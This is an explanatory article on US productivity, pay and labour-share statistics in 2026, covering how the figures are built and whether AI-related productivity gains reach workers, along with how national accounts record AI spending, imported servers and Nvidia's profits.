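# Is the AI productivity boom reaching workers? The evidence on pay and jobs, and how AI use is measured

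## What productivity, pay and the labour share measure

Labour productivity is the value of what an economy produces in an average hour of work, adjusted for inflation. Over the long run it limits how far pay can rise, because without producing more per hour, an economy can pay workers more only by giving less to someone else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is the US federal agency that tracks jobs, pay and consumer prices. According to its *Estimating the US labor share*, US hourly pay and productivity grew at about the same rate from 1947 to 1973, and pay has lagged since.

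AI systems that write text and code have revived interest in the gap between productivity and pay. Businesses began to adopt them widely after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports productivity growth of 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 0.7% for inflation-adjusted hourly pay. How much of the productivity growth comes from AI and whether workers gain from it are separate questions, and the answers to both depend on what the official figures count.

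### Output per hour

BLS calculates labour productivity by dividing real output by the hours worked by employees, business owners and unpaid family workers. Real output is output adjusted for price changes using a price index called a deflator. Output here means value added, which is the value of what a business produces minus the cost of its intermediate inputs, the goods and services used up in production. A bakery's value added is the value of its bread minus the cost of the flour and electricity.

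The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), part of the Commerce Department, estimates output and total compensation. BLS estimates hours, mainly from a monthly survey in which employers report the hours they pay for. As BLS's *Technical notes* explain, it then subtracts paid leave and adds off-the-clock work, which it estimates from a household survey. The headline figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which made up about 76% of GDP in 2024. It excludes government and non-profit bodies because BEA estimates their output largely from what they pay their staff, a method that builds in near-zero productivity growth.

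Output per hour can rise for many reasons. To sort them, economists use growth accounting, a method that goes back to the work of Robert Solow in the 1950s:

*growth in labour productivity = (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share of costs × growth in labour composition) + growth in total factor productivity*

Capital deepening is growth in capital, such as equipment and software, per hour worked. Labour composition adjusts for the age, education and sex of the workforce, so that a shift towards better-paid kinds of worker counts as more labour. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the productivity growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital deepening and labour composition. If capital accounts for 40% of costs, 2% more capital per hour adds 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth. If productivity grew by 3% and the make-up of the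 workforce did not change, the other 2.2 points are TFP. BLS's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) splits that year's productivity growth of 2.2% into 0.9 points from capital deepening, 0.4 from labour composition and 0.8 from TFP, which don't sum exactly because of rounding.

AI could show up in either capital deepening or TFP. A company that buys servers to run AI models adds to capital deepening. A company whose lawyers draft contracts faster with a nearly free tool adds to TFP. But TFP is a residual, and BLS's *Productivity Measures*, a chapter of the agency's handbook, lists better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms among its other sources, so a rise in TFP is weak evidence of gains from AI in particular. The calculation also assumes perfect competition and constant returns to scale, which lets BLS use each input's share of costs as a proxy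 for how much it adds to output.

### Pay per hour and the labour share

Hourly compensation includes wages, bonuses, employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance, and the payroll taxes that employers pay. BLS calculates real hourly compensation by adjusting this figure with the Consumer Price Index, which tracks the prices of what households buy. Unit labour cost is hourly compensation divided by output per hour, or what a business spends on labour for each unit it makes.

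The labour share is the percentage of the value of output that goes to workers as compensation, with both measured in current dollars. BLS put it at 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses Commerce Department figures to report another measure, as a share of gross domestic income. That measure covers the whole economy and counts only employees' pay, so its level is not comparable with the BLS figure, and only changes within each series are informative.

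The BLS measure is weakest in how it treats the self-employed. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop, and nobody records the split, so BLS assumes that owners earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, that assumption put owners' estimated pay above their entire income, which is impossible. The economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, whose 2013 work BLS summarises, traced about a third of the measured fall in the labour share to this assumption.

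Many owners of professional firms also changed their company's legal form to cut their tax bills, which turned what had counted as pay into profit. The economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, reports an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that such changes account for about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share. This third can't be added to the third estimated by Elsby and colleagues, because the two concern different measures and different problems.

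BLS measures the labour share against gross output, which includes production that only replaces worn-out capital. Computers and software need replacing sooner than most machinery, so an economy that relies more on them has less output left to share after replacing them. BLS suggests using net output, which subtracts depreciation, to study how far workers share in what an economy can consume, and gross output to study whether pay keeps up with productivity.

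### How the three fit together

Write W for hourly compensation in dollars, H for hours, Y for real output and P for the price of output. Workers receive W × H, and output is worth P × Y. So:

*labour share = (W × H) ÷ (P × Y) = (W ÷ P) ÷ (Y ÷ H)*

The labour share is hourly pay, adjusted for output prices, divided by output per hour. For small changes, its growth rate is therefore the growth of W, minus output-price inflation, minus productivity growth. Real hourly compensation, however, uses consumer prices. Putting consumer prices into the equation gives:

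*productivity growth − growth in real hourly compensation = percentage fall in the labour share + (consumer-price inflation − output-price inflation)*

This is true by definition, so it cannot show whether AI, trade, weaker unions or something else caused the gap.

In a hypothetical economy with constant prices, output per hour rises 3%, from $50 to $51.50, and hourly pay rises 1%, from $30 to $30.30. The labour share falls by 1.2 percentage points, from 60% to 58.8%, although every worker may be better off. The fall is about 2% of the original share, which matches the 2-point gap between productivity growth and pay growth. Pay would have had to reach $30.90 to keep the share at 60%.

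Pass-through is the part of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay. Its size depends on whether it is measured in dollars or in growth rates, so readers need to know which one an estimate uses. In this example, workers received 30 cents of an extra $1.50, which is a fifth. Their pay grew 1% while productivity grew 3%, so pass-through measured in growth rates was a third.

If consumer prices rise by 1% while the prices of what businesses sell stay flat, the labour share is still 58.8%, but the $30.30 buys only what $30 bought before. Real pay has not grown, and the gap with productivity is 3 points, with 2 from the labour share and 1 from prices. Bernstein's version of the identity has a single term for inflation, which is convenient but leaves out the part of the gap that comes from prices.

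The price term has been large in US data. The table uses figures from Giandrea and Sprague's *Changes in the compensation–productivity gap, the labor share, and the price deflator*, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means pay fell behind.

| Period | Productivity growth minus real pay growth (points a year) | Due to the labour share | Due to prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
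| 1973–1990 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 1990–2000 | 0.68 | −0.08 | 0.77 |
| 2000–2015 | 1.13 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

From 1973 to 2000 nearly all of the gap came from prices. The labour share became the larger part only after 2000.

Computer manufacturing is the extreme case of productivity growing faster than pay. *Understanding the labor productivity and compensation gap* (2017), a BLS study, compared 183 industries between 1987 and 2015. Output per hour among makers of computers and related equipment grew by 16.0% a year, while hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, fell by 3.4% a year. Adjusted for the price of computers instead, pay rose by 14.0% a year. Computer prices fell so much that the extra output brought in little extra money per hour worked, and most of the gain went to people who bought computers rather than to employers.

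A gap between productivity and pay does not mean the link between them is broken. Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers (2021) point out that output per hour always exceeds hourly pay as long as capital earns anything. They say the two diverge when the gap widens over time, and call pay "delinked" only if faster or slower productivity growth makes no difference to how fast pay grows. Pay can diverge from productivity for years because something else is holding it down, and still respond to productivity gains.

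Stansbury and Summers (2018), in *Productivity and Pay*, used US data since the Second World War to test whether pay rises with productivity. They reasoned that if technology were driving the gap between the two, the gap should widen faster when productivity grows faster. They found no substantial evidence of that, and concluded that faster productivity growth would probably raise both average and median pay close to one-for-one. This is the best reason to expect workers to gain from an AI boom. But the result is an average over earlier technologies, and AI may replace labour more than those did.

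### Average pay and typical pay

Real hourly compensation and the labour share both combine all workers' pay, so a chief executive's bonus and a cleaner's wage go into the same total. If a firm's five employees earn $15, $20, $25, $30 and $60 an hour, the average is $30 and the median, the pay of the person in the middle, is $25. If the best-paid employee gets a rise of $1.50 and the other four get nothing, the average goes up to $30.30, the same 1% rise as in the invented economy above, but the median stays at $25.

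The United States has had a slower version of this for decades. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning think tank in Washington, estimates in *Contributions to gap between median hourly compensation and productivity growth, 1979-2019* that average hourly compensation grew by 0.99% a year, median hourly compensation by 0.38% and productivity, net of depreciation, by 1.36%. EPI attributes 62% of the gap between productivity and median pay to growing inequality among workers, 19% to the falling labour share and 19% to the difference in prices. Between 2000 and 2019, prices account for only 8%, far less than in the BLS figures for 2000 to 2015. The two calculations cover different parts of the economy and treat depreciation differently, and the split is sensitive to such choices.

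Other rich countries show a similar pattern. The OECD's *Decoupling of wages from productivity* attributes the lag in median pay to falling labour shares and a falling ratio of median to average wages, and concludes that higher productivity is no longer enough to raise the typical worker's real wage. This conflicts less with Stansbury and Summers than it seems to, because the OECD paper describes a divergence between pay and productivity, while they tested whether the two are linked.

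"Typical" pay has more than one definition. EPI's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) follows the average pay of production and non-supervisory workers, who make up roughly 80% of the private-sector workforce. This measure leaves out senior managers but is still an average. The main household survey records very high earnings only up to a ceiling, which affects average pay but not the median. In 2026 the Chicago Fed examined a change in how the survey applies that ceiling, and how average and median wages can lead to different conclusions about how workers are doing.

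### From AI use to pay

Several steps lie between an AI tool and higher pay, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. Workers have to use the tool, and it has to save them time or improve their work. The company has to turn that into more output or lower costs, and the result has to show up in the national accounts as higher real value added per hour. The gain can then go into pay, profits or lower prices, and the company may employ more people or fewer.

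A company's value added can rise by less than its sales. Suppose an AI service lets a company sell $2.00 more per hour of work and costs it 50 cents per hour. The service is an intermediate input, so the company's value added rises by $1.50 per hour, and the other 50 cents is revenue for the supplier. AI can also affect hiring before it saves any time, because an employer who expects it to do a job next year may stop hiring for that job now.

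How a company uses saved time matters as much as how much time it saves. Suppose a company with a labour share of 60% adopts a tool of negligible cost that lets everyone do 40 hours of work in 38.

| What happens to the saved time | Output per hour | Hourly pay in dollars | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff stay 40 hours and produce no more | unchanged | unchanged | 60% |
| Staff produce 5.3% more, at the same prices | +5.3% | unchanged | 57% |
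| Staff produce 5.3% more, and prices fall by 5% | +5.3% | unchanged | 60% |
| The company cuts 5% of jobs and produces the same | +5.3% | unchanged | 57% |
| Staff leave two hours early on the same weekly pay | +5.3% | +5.3% | 60% |

If staff still work 40 hours and produce no more, the time saved doesn't show up in the productivity statistics, because BLS counts coffee breaks and idle time at work as hours worked. The other four outcomes all look the same in the productivity figures, though they affect the people involved very differently.

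Lower prices help workers as consumers, including those whose employers have never used AI, and raise real hourly compensation even if nobody gets a pay rise. The benefit depends on what people buy. A fall in the price of accounting software benefits households only once the businesses that use it cut their own prices.

Gains that workers take as shorter hours are harder to see. If someone works two hours less a week for the same weekly pay, their annual earnings stay flat while their hourly pay rises. Hourly pay data may also miss the gain, because employers report the hours they pay for, and a salaried employee who finishes early may still be recorded as working a full week.

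## What national statistics show about productivity and pay

BLS figures released on 8 December 2026 show that US productivity grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, while real pay grew 0.7%. The labour share was 52.7%.

The headline figure was higher because BLS states quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. On that basis, productivity rose 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Over the three months themselves, output per hour rose about 1.2%, as output grew and hours did not change.

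BLS also compares whole business cycles, which evens out booms and slumps. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the current cycle began at the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. Had it kept growing at the older rate, output per hour would now be about 5% lower. But growth has averaged 2.2% a year since 1947, so the recent rate is ordinary for the post-war period and looks like a boom mainly because the years before it were slow.

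AI is only one possible cause of the improvement in productivity, which began three years before ChatGPT's release. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of the consultancy Oxford Economics credits heavy investment in equipment and research. He adds that many workers found better jobs after the pandemic, stayed in them and became more skilled.

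Nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, show a wider gap between productivity and pay growth. Their productivity rose 5.0% over the year and their unit labour costs fell 0.8%, which implies that hourly pay rose by about 4.2%. Hourly pay in the whole nonfarm business sector also rose 4.2%, so corporate employees' pay grew no faster than average despite their faster productivity growth. Profits per unit of real output rose 18.7%. Profits are a much smaller share of corporate income than pay, so the same change in dollars is a larger percentage change in profits.

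BLS may revise the 5.0% figure. It estimates corporate output from the incomes companies generate, and those data change a good deal as tax and accounting records come in. In November BLS cut its estimate of corporate productivity growth in 2025 from 2.9% to 2.1%.

### Splitting the year's gap

Productivity grew 1.7 percentage points more than real pay over the year. By definition, this gap equals the percentage fall in the labour share plus consumer-price inflation minus output-price inflation.

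The labour share fell from about 53.9% in the third quarter of 2025 to 52.7%, a drop of 1.2 percentage points, or 2.2%. The starting figure is calculated from BLS's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series, which in November put the share at 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, down 1.6% over the year. Fortune (2026) reported 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025 in January, but BLS has since revised its accounts.

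Hourly compensation rose 4.2% before inflation and 0.7% after it, so consumer prices rose about 3.5%. Output prices rose 4.1% in the November release, and the December labour share implies about the same increase. The price term is therefore −0.6 points, and the two parts add up to the 1.7-point gap, apart from rounding. The table shows the same calculation for the two previous years, using BLS's annual averages.

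| Period | Productivity growth minus real pay growth (points) | Due to the labour share | Due to prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 1.7 | 2.2 | −0.6 |

In 2024, real pay grew more slowly than productivity because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what businesses sold, while workers' share of output barely changed. In the latest year, real pay lagged because workers' share of output fell. The gap would have been larger if the prices of what businesses sold had not risen faster than consumer prices.

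Most of that fall came from a jump in prices. BLS's indexes imply that the labour share fell from about 54.0% in the first quarter of 2026 to about 53.2% in the second. Output prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0% in the second quarter, while unit labour costs rose at only 0.9%. Productivity grew at an unremarkable 2.1% rate that quarter. The third-quarter burst in productivity lowered the labour share by roughly another half a percentage point.

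Hourly pay would have had to rise about 6.6% over the year to keep workers' share of output constant. It rose 4.2%, the same as in 2025, although output prices rose faster than in 2025, when they rose 2.4%.

Pay often lags when inflation rises because employers usually set wages once a year, but it can catch up later. Real hourly compensation grew 0.1% in 2023 and 2.2% in 2024. Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, told Marketplace that inflation is eroding pay growth, and that cooler inflation with continued productivity gains could benefit both sides. If inflation cools and the labour share stays near 52.7%, the explanation that pay is temporarily lagging inflation will look much weaker.

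### How little one quarter proves

BLS first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%, then revised it to 4.9% a month later. Nearly all of the revision came from output growth, which BLS raised by 1.2 points. The government had already raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% (Mutikani 2026).

Other recent quarters have moved as much, in both directions.

| Quarter | First estimate of productivity growth (annual rate) | Estimate in late 2026 |
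|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

BLS (2026) cut its estimate of productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%, then restored it to 0.8% before raising it to 1.4%. The five revisions averaged 0.9 points in size, more than the difference between the 2007–2019 growth rate and the present one. But the average of the five growth rates rose only from 2.7% to 2.8%. Errors in single quarters partly cancel, so rates over a year or a business cycle are better evidence.

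Pay figures have also been unstable. In September, BLS reported that real hourly compensation had fallen 0.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs site, had already described workers as producing more for declining real pay. By November, the estimate for the same four quarters had changed to a 1.1% rise.

Revisions also make it risky to compare labour shares from different releases. BLS published 52.8% for the second quarter in September and 52.7% for the third in December, a difference of 0.1 points. The second-quarter figure predates the annual update of the national accounts, and on the newer data the share fell by about half a point between the two quarters.

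### The fall since 1947

The labour share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). It then stayed roughly between 60% and 65% until early this century. Popular Information (2026), a politics newsletter, gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000. Since 2010 the share has mostly been between 54% and 57%.

Workers' share of output has fallen by about 11 percentage points since 2000, and well over half of that drop had happened by the early 2010s. By 2022 the share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression, according to an abstract by the economist Loukas Karabarbounis reproduced in Jayakumar's *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026). ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, so AI did not start the decline, though it may be affecting the share now.

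The latest year's fall of 1.2 points is about three times the average annual fall since 2000. It also follows a post-pandemic rise in the rate of return on capital in nonfinancial corporations, which has stayed high by historical standards, according to the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, whom Phillips quotes.

### Does the fall depend on how it is measured?

Data on nonfinancial corporations provide a check on how BLS treats the self-employed, because the sector excludes unincorporated businesses and so requires no estimate of their owners' pay. Unit labour costs in the sector fell 0.8% over the year. The labour share therefore fell there too, unless prices dropped by at least as much, which is hard to reconcile with an 18.7% rise in unit profits. Relabelling owners' pay as profit also affects corporate figures, but this has happened over decades and would not explain a sudden drop in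 2026.

Employee pay as a share of gross domestic income, the measure Main Street Independent reported, also requires no such guess. It fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which it is below half. If anything, the comparison with 1929 understates the decline, because far more Americans then were farmers and shopkeepers, whose earnings this measure doesn't count as pay. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) adds that corporate profits reached a record share of income in the same quarter.

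Heavy spending on chips and software could raise depreciation, which would lower labour's share of gross output even if its share of net output held steady. If depreciation is 18% of gross output, a gross labour share of 53.9% equals 65.7% of net output. For the net share to stay at 65.7% while the gross share drops to 52.7%, depreciation would have to rise to 19.8% of gross output within a year.

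That would be a very large jump, even in a data-centre boom. BLS also counts depreciation as a cost, so the rise in unit profits is what remained after subtracting it. Depreciation may have contributed to the year's fall, but it is unlikely to account for most of it. It matters more over decades, since computers and software have become a larger part of the capital stock, and the long decline is smaller after subtracting depreciation.

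### Why the share has fallen

One long-standing explanation for slow wage growth is that workers have lost the power to bargain for their share of the gains. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that slow wage growth comes from policy choices, including the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage, and has little to do with technology.

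The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, points to the years from 1947 to 1973, when productivity grew about 3% a year and most people's pay rose quickly. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with just over 6% now. The minimum wage rose at roughly the same rate as productivity until 1968. Baker writes that if it had kept doing so, it would now be close to $28 an hour, more than the median worker earns.

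Baker compares the United States with Canada to show that the decline of American unions was a choice. Canada has a similar economy, but its union membership has fallen far less. He traces the difference to American law, beginning with the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which barred unions and employers from agreeing that everyone a union represents must help pay for it. Penalties for firing organisers are also trivial. Baker doubts that AI will produce a productivity boom, but argues that sharing one would be easier than achieving it.

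The timing only partly fits this account. Union membership and the real minimum wage were falling long before 2000, but the labour share held up until then. Weak unions and a low minimum wage better explain why typical pay fell behind average pay, which accounts for most of the gap in the Economic Policy Institute's own figures. Bargaining power in a broader sense may still matter now. Employers competed for staff just after the pandemic, but openings have since become scarce and workers have stayed in their jobs, which takes away the threat of leaving that often gets a worker a raise.

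Globalisation fits the timing better. GDN Online, a Bahraini newspaper, lists it, along with weaker unions, among the causes of the long decline in the labour share. Imports and offshoring hit American factories hardest in the 2000s, when the labour share dropped most, but they do little to explain 2026. In the latest year, hourly pay in manufacturing rose 5.2% while productivity fell 0.1%. BLS measures manufacturing output differently from that of the whole sector, but a gap that large suggests that pay is lagging productivity in other industries.

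Firms in Britain and the euro area could buy the same computers as American firms and faced the same Chinese competition. Output per hour in both economies grew by roughly 1% a year or less between the financial crisis and the pandemic, so there was less growth to share. Yet the labour share in both was roughly flat between 2000 and the early 2020s, while the American share fell by several percentage points. Karabarbounis finds declines in other countries too, so the United States is not the only case. Still, the contrast suggests that technology and trade do not fully explain the American decline, and that something more particular to the United States contributed, such as its labour law or the size and profitability of its largest companies.

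A company that faces little competition can charge more above its costs, and the extra goes to its owners. The figures for 2026 fit this pattern, with output prices rising 4.1% over the year and unit labour costs 1.8%. The high return on capital fits too, because if firms were simply replacing workers with machines in competitive markets, they would own more capital, but competition should push the return on it back towards normal. This evidence doesn't prove that weak competition is the cause, since a rise in commodity prices would also raise both profits and output prices.

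Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to affect the labour share. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he told a Yale audience in November that much depends on whether AI companies keep competing. If they do, AI could become a cheap commodity whose gains spread widely, as the internet's did. If a few companies win, the gains would go to their owners and the labour share would keep falling.

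Paul Krugman's *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (October 2026) argues that AI could crowd out jobs without doing anybody's work, by drawing investment into data centres that employ few people. It cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that a typical 200-megawatt data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. Once running, it employs between 50 and 150 people. The average American worker has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets to work with, so the same money spent elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs.

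This matters only if data centres take money away from other investment. *AI Versus Everything Else* (Krugman, 2026) argues that they do. Since the start of 2023, business investment in information technology and software has risen as a percentage of GDP, while all other investment has fallen. Krugman thinks this happens mainly through interest rates. AI companies borrow heavily, which raises rates and leads builders of homes, offices and factories to cut back. Higher rates deter AI companies less because interest costs matter less for chips that lose their value in a few years. Other investment also rose during the technology boom of the 1990s. Krugman attributes that mostly to a surge of money from abroad, which he does not see this time.

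Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest cloud companies to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres through 2032. Krugman calculates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than if it were invested elsewhere. He expects workers to accept lower pay as demand for their labour falls, rather than ten million more people to become unemployed. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he concludes that wages will grow more slowly and might even fall in real terms.

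The ten million figure is a rough calculation, as Krugman acknowledges, and it probably overstates the effect. It assumes that each dollar spent on data centres displaces a dollar of other investment, and that the displaced dollar would have supported as many jobs as the average one. But housing is among the investments Krugman says AI is crowding out, and a finished house provides almost no jobs. High inflation raises interest rates too, so AI may not be the only cause of the fall in other investment.

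Krugman's argument also does not account for the years before 2023, and he presents it as a reason for the decline in the labour share to speed up. If he is right, pay growth should weaken over several years as the rest of the economy goes without new factories and offices. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay still grew as fast in dollars as it had in 2025, and the labour share fell because prices rose.

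## How national accounts record software and AI services

Gross domestic product (GDP) has no separate category for AI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) builds US GDP from supply and use tables, which list what each industry makes and who buys it, and AI falls under many products and industries. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) point out in a BEA working paper, *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, that the tables' thousands of categories include three for powered circular-saw blades for woodworking but none for AI alone. AI chips are counted with other semiconductors, AI models with other software, and data centres with other buildings and computers.

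Whether spending on AI adds to GDP also depends on who the buyer is. BEA can calculate GDP by adding up every producer's value added, every final user's spending (minus imports) or everyone's income, and the three totals should agree. A household's purchase counts as final spending. A business's purchase of the same thing counts as either investment, which adds to GDP, or an intermediate input, which BEA subtracts from the business's output to get its value added. The table draws on examples from *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a paper by Bank of Italy economists.

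| Purchase | Where it goes in the accounts | Direct effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A household's chatbot subscription | Consumer spending | Raises it |
| A company's chatbot subscription | Intermediate input | None, unless the company produces more |
| An AI tool that a company orders and uses for years | Software investment | Raises it |
| Cloud computing that an AI lab buys to train a model | Research and development investment | Raises it |
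| A foreign firm's use of a US data centre | Exports of computer services | Raises it |
| A server made abroad | Investment and imports | None |

Nobody has data on how much AI goes to final users and how much to businesses as an input. In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues assumed that a large part went to final users, because few firms outside the AI industry were using it much. That assumption gets weaker as more businesses adopt AI.

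### Three ways to spend $100 on AI

Suppose a consulting firm sells households $1,000 of advice a year, buys no inputs and pays its staff $600. It then spends $100 on AI, but its sales stay the same for now.

If the firm buys a subscription, BEA treats the $100 as an intermediate input. The firm's value added falls to $900 and the AI supplier's rises by $100, so GDP stays at $1,000. Highfill and colleagues describe a similar case in which a software company pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months and writes a program that it sells for $100. The accounts record $25 of value added at the AI company and $75 at the software company. Any gain from the time the tool saves ends up in the software company's profits, where nobody can separate it from other gains.

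If the firm instead pays the supplier $100 to build an AI tool that it will use for years, BEA counts the $100 as investment. The firm's value added stays at $1,000, the supplier adds $100, and GDP is $1,100. In the BEA paper's example of such a purchase, $60 goes to workers at the developer and its suppliers, and $40 to their owners. The table below assumes the same split for the subscription.

If the firm buys an imported server, investment rises by $100 and BEA subtracts $100 of imports, so GDP stays at $1,000. The subtraction cancels the $100 counted as investment, because the server wasn't made in the United States. It doesn't mean that imports shrink the economy.

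| The firm's $100 goes on | GDP | Workers' pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the purchase) | $1,000 | $600 | 60% |
| A subscription | $1,000 | $660 | 66% |
| Software it will use for years | $1,100 | $660 | 60% |
| An imported server | $1,000 | $600 | 60% |

The subscription and the custom software take the same amount of work to supply, but output per hour is 10% higher with the software. The labour share is higher with the subscription because the supplier's workers have been paid while total output hasn't grown. The example exaggerates the effect because the purchase is large for a firm this size, but a smaller purchase would shift the figures in the same direction. Treating AI spending as a running cost makes GDP and productivity look lower, and the labour share look higher, than treating it as investment.

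National accountants treat software as an asset if a firm uses it in production for more than a year. A fee for each AI query buys a service that is used up once the model answers, while a model that a firm has adapted to its own records may last for years. Company accountants have no clearer guidance, because American accounting rules include no standard specific to AI, according to *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm Crowe. Finance departments therefore apply older rules on software and research. Under those rules, a firm can count the fees it pays outside developers and the wages of staff who work on a software project as an asset, according to Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development*.

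BEA makes its own estimates of software investment instead of simply copying companies' books. For packaged software, it starts from the receipts that sellers report. Its estimates can differ widely from what companies record. In 1998 a Census Bureau survey of capital spending found only $11.7 billion of software, partly because many firms didn't treat software as capital. BEA's estimate for custom software and software that firms wrote themselves was $92.2 billion.

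### The work that firms never count as investment

Besides buying AI, firms spend money cleaning up their data, writing and testing instructions for the models, retraining staff and reorganising work. *Counting AI*, a proposal for better AI statistics from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that most of this work builds something lasting, but that accounting rules treat it as an ordinary cost.

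Suppose a firm's staff work 1,000 hours a year and produce $100 of output an hour. In the first year they spend 50 of those hours redesigning their work to use AI, so the firm sells $95,000 of output. In the second year the redesign is finished, and they produce $105,000. Measured productivity falls 5%, then rises 10.5%. If the accounts counted the 50 hours as $5,000 of investment, productivity would stay flat in the first year and rise 5% in the second.

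Economists call this dip and rebound a J-curve. It makes productivity growth look too low while firms are investing in AI and too high once they stop, so a jump in productivity may partly come from earlier work that wasn't counted at the time. The uncounted amounts can be large. Brookings cites research that put uncounted spending on such intangible assets at about $800 billion in 2003, long before generative AI.

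### Imported servers and Nvidia's missing profits

Imports offset much of the AI boom's direct effect on GDP. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending contributed about 0.75 percentage points to GDP before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis subtracts too much for imports, because part of the price of an imported server pays for work done in the United States.

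Most AI servers contain chips from Nvidia, a Californian company that designs chips and pays others, mainly in Asia, to make them. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives a simplified example. Nvidia pays foreign manufacturers $10,000 to make a chip and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign company, which puts it in a server and sells it to an American data centre for $50,000. Foreign firms have added $20,000 of value and Nvidia $30,000. BEA records $50,000 of investment and $50,000 of imports, which cancel out, so the chip adds nothing to GDP. To include Nvidia's $30,000 in GDP, BEA would have to record it as an export.

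Nvidia's chip sales don't appear as exports because customs officials record goods that cross the American border, and Nvidia sells its chips while they are still abroad. Nvidia also doesn't charge its manufacturers for using its designs. Such a charge would count as an export of intellectual property. BEA has another category for goods that American firms buy and resell abroad, but it covers only goods resold unchanged, and Nvidia has its chips tested and packaged first. BEA confirmed to Epoch AI that neither customs documents nor other sources provide the data it would need to record these sales.

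Apple also has its products made abroad, but most of the value it adds is counted in US GDP. It sells iPhones in the United States for more than it pays to import them, and its foreign subsidiaries pay the American parent company for its intellectual property.

Epoch AI estimates that the missing profits lowered measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. That is noticeable next to the second quarter's annual rate of 2.2%, but less so next to the 4.3% in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Epoch AI uses Nvidia's American operating income as a stand-in for its missing value added, so the estimate is approximate and could be too high or too low. It also projects that the gap could approach two points a year by the end of 2028, but this assumes that Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially.

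The nonfarm business sector makes up about three-quarters of GDP, so a 0.3-point gap in GDP growth is a gap of about 0.4 points in the sector's output growth. If the estimate also holds for the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew by about 2.8% rather than 2.4%, and the labour share fell by about 1.4 points rather than 1.2. Nvidia's profits would have added to output without adding to workers' pay. The extra productivity would come from designing chips, so it would not show whether the businesses that use them have become more productive.

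Nvidia's profits do appear in gross domestic income, BEA's total of incomes, so this error doesn't affect the share of that total going to employees, which fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. BEA's figures for nonfinancial corporations also come from incomes and include the profits. That may explain some of the 2.6-point gap between productivity growth at nonfinancial corporations and in the whole nonfarm business sector, but probably no more than about 0.6 points.

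Carpinelli and colleagues suggest that official statistics may also leave some servers out of investment by misclassifying them as intermediate inputs. If BEA counts such a server as an import but not as investment, the purchase lowers GDP by the server's full price. *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, from the economics newsletter The Overshoot, estimates that GDP would be about 0.4% higher if official data fully included capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. This estimate can't be added to Epoch AI's 0.3 points, because it is a gap in the level of GDP and Epoch AI's figure is a gap in the growth rate.

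### Own-account software

Many firms write software for their own use, such as a bank's fraud-detection system. Nobody buys this own-account software, so it has no market price, and BEA values it at what it cost to make. Most of that cost is programmers' pay, which BEA estimates mainly from data on how many programmers firms employ and what they earn.

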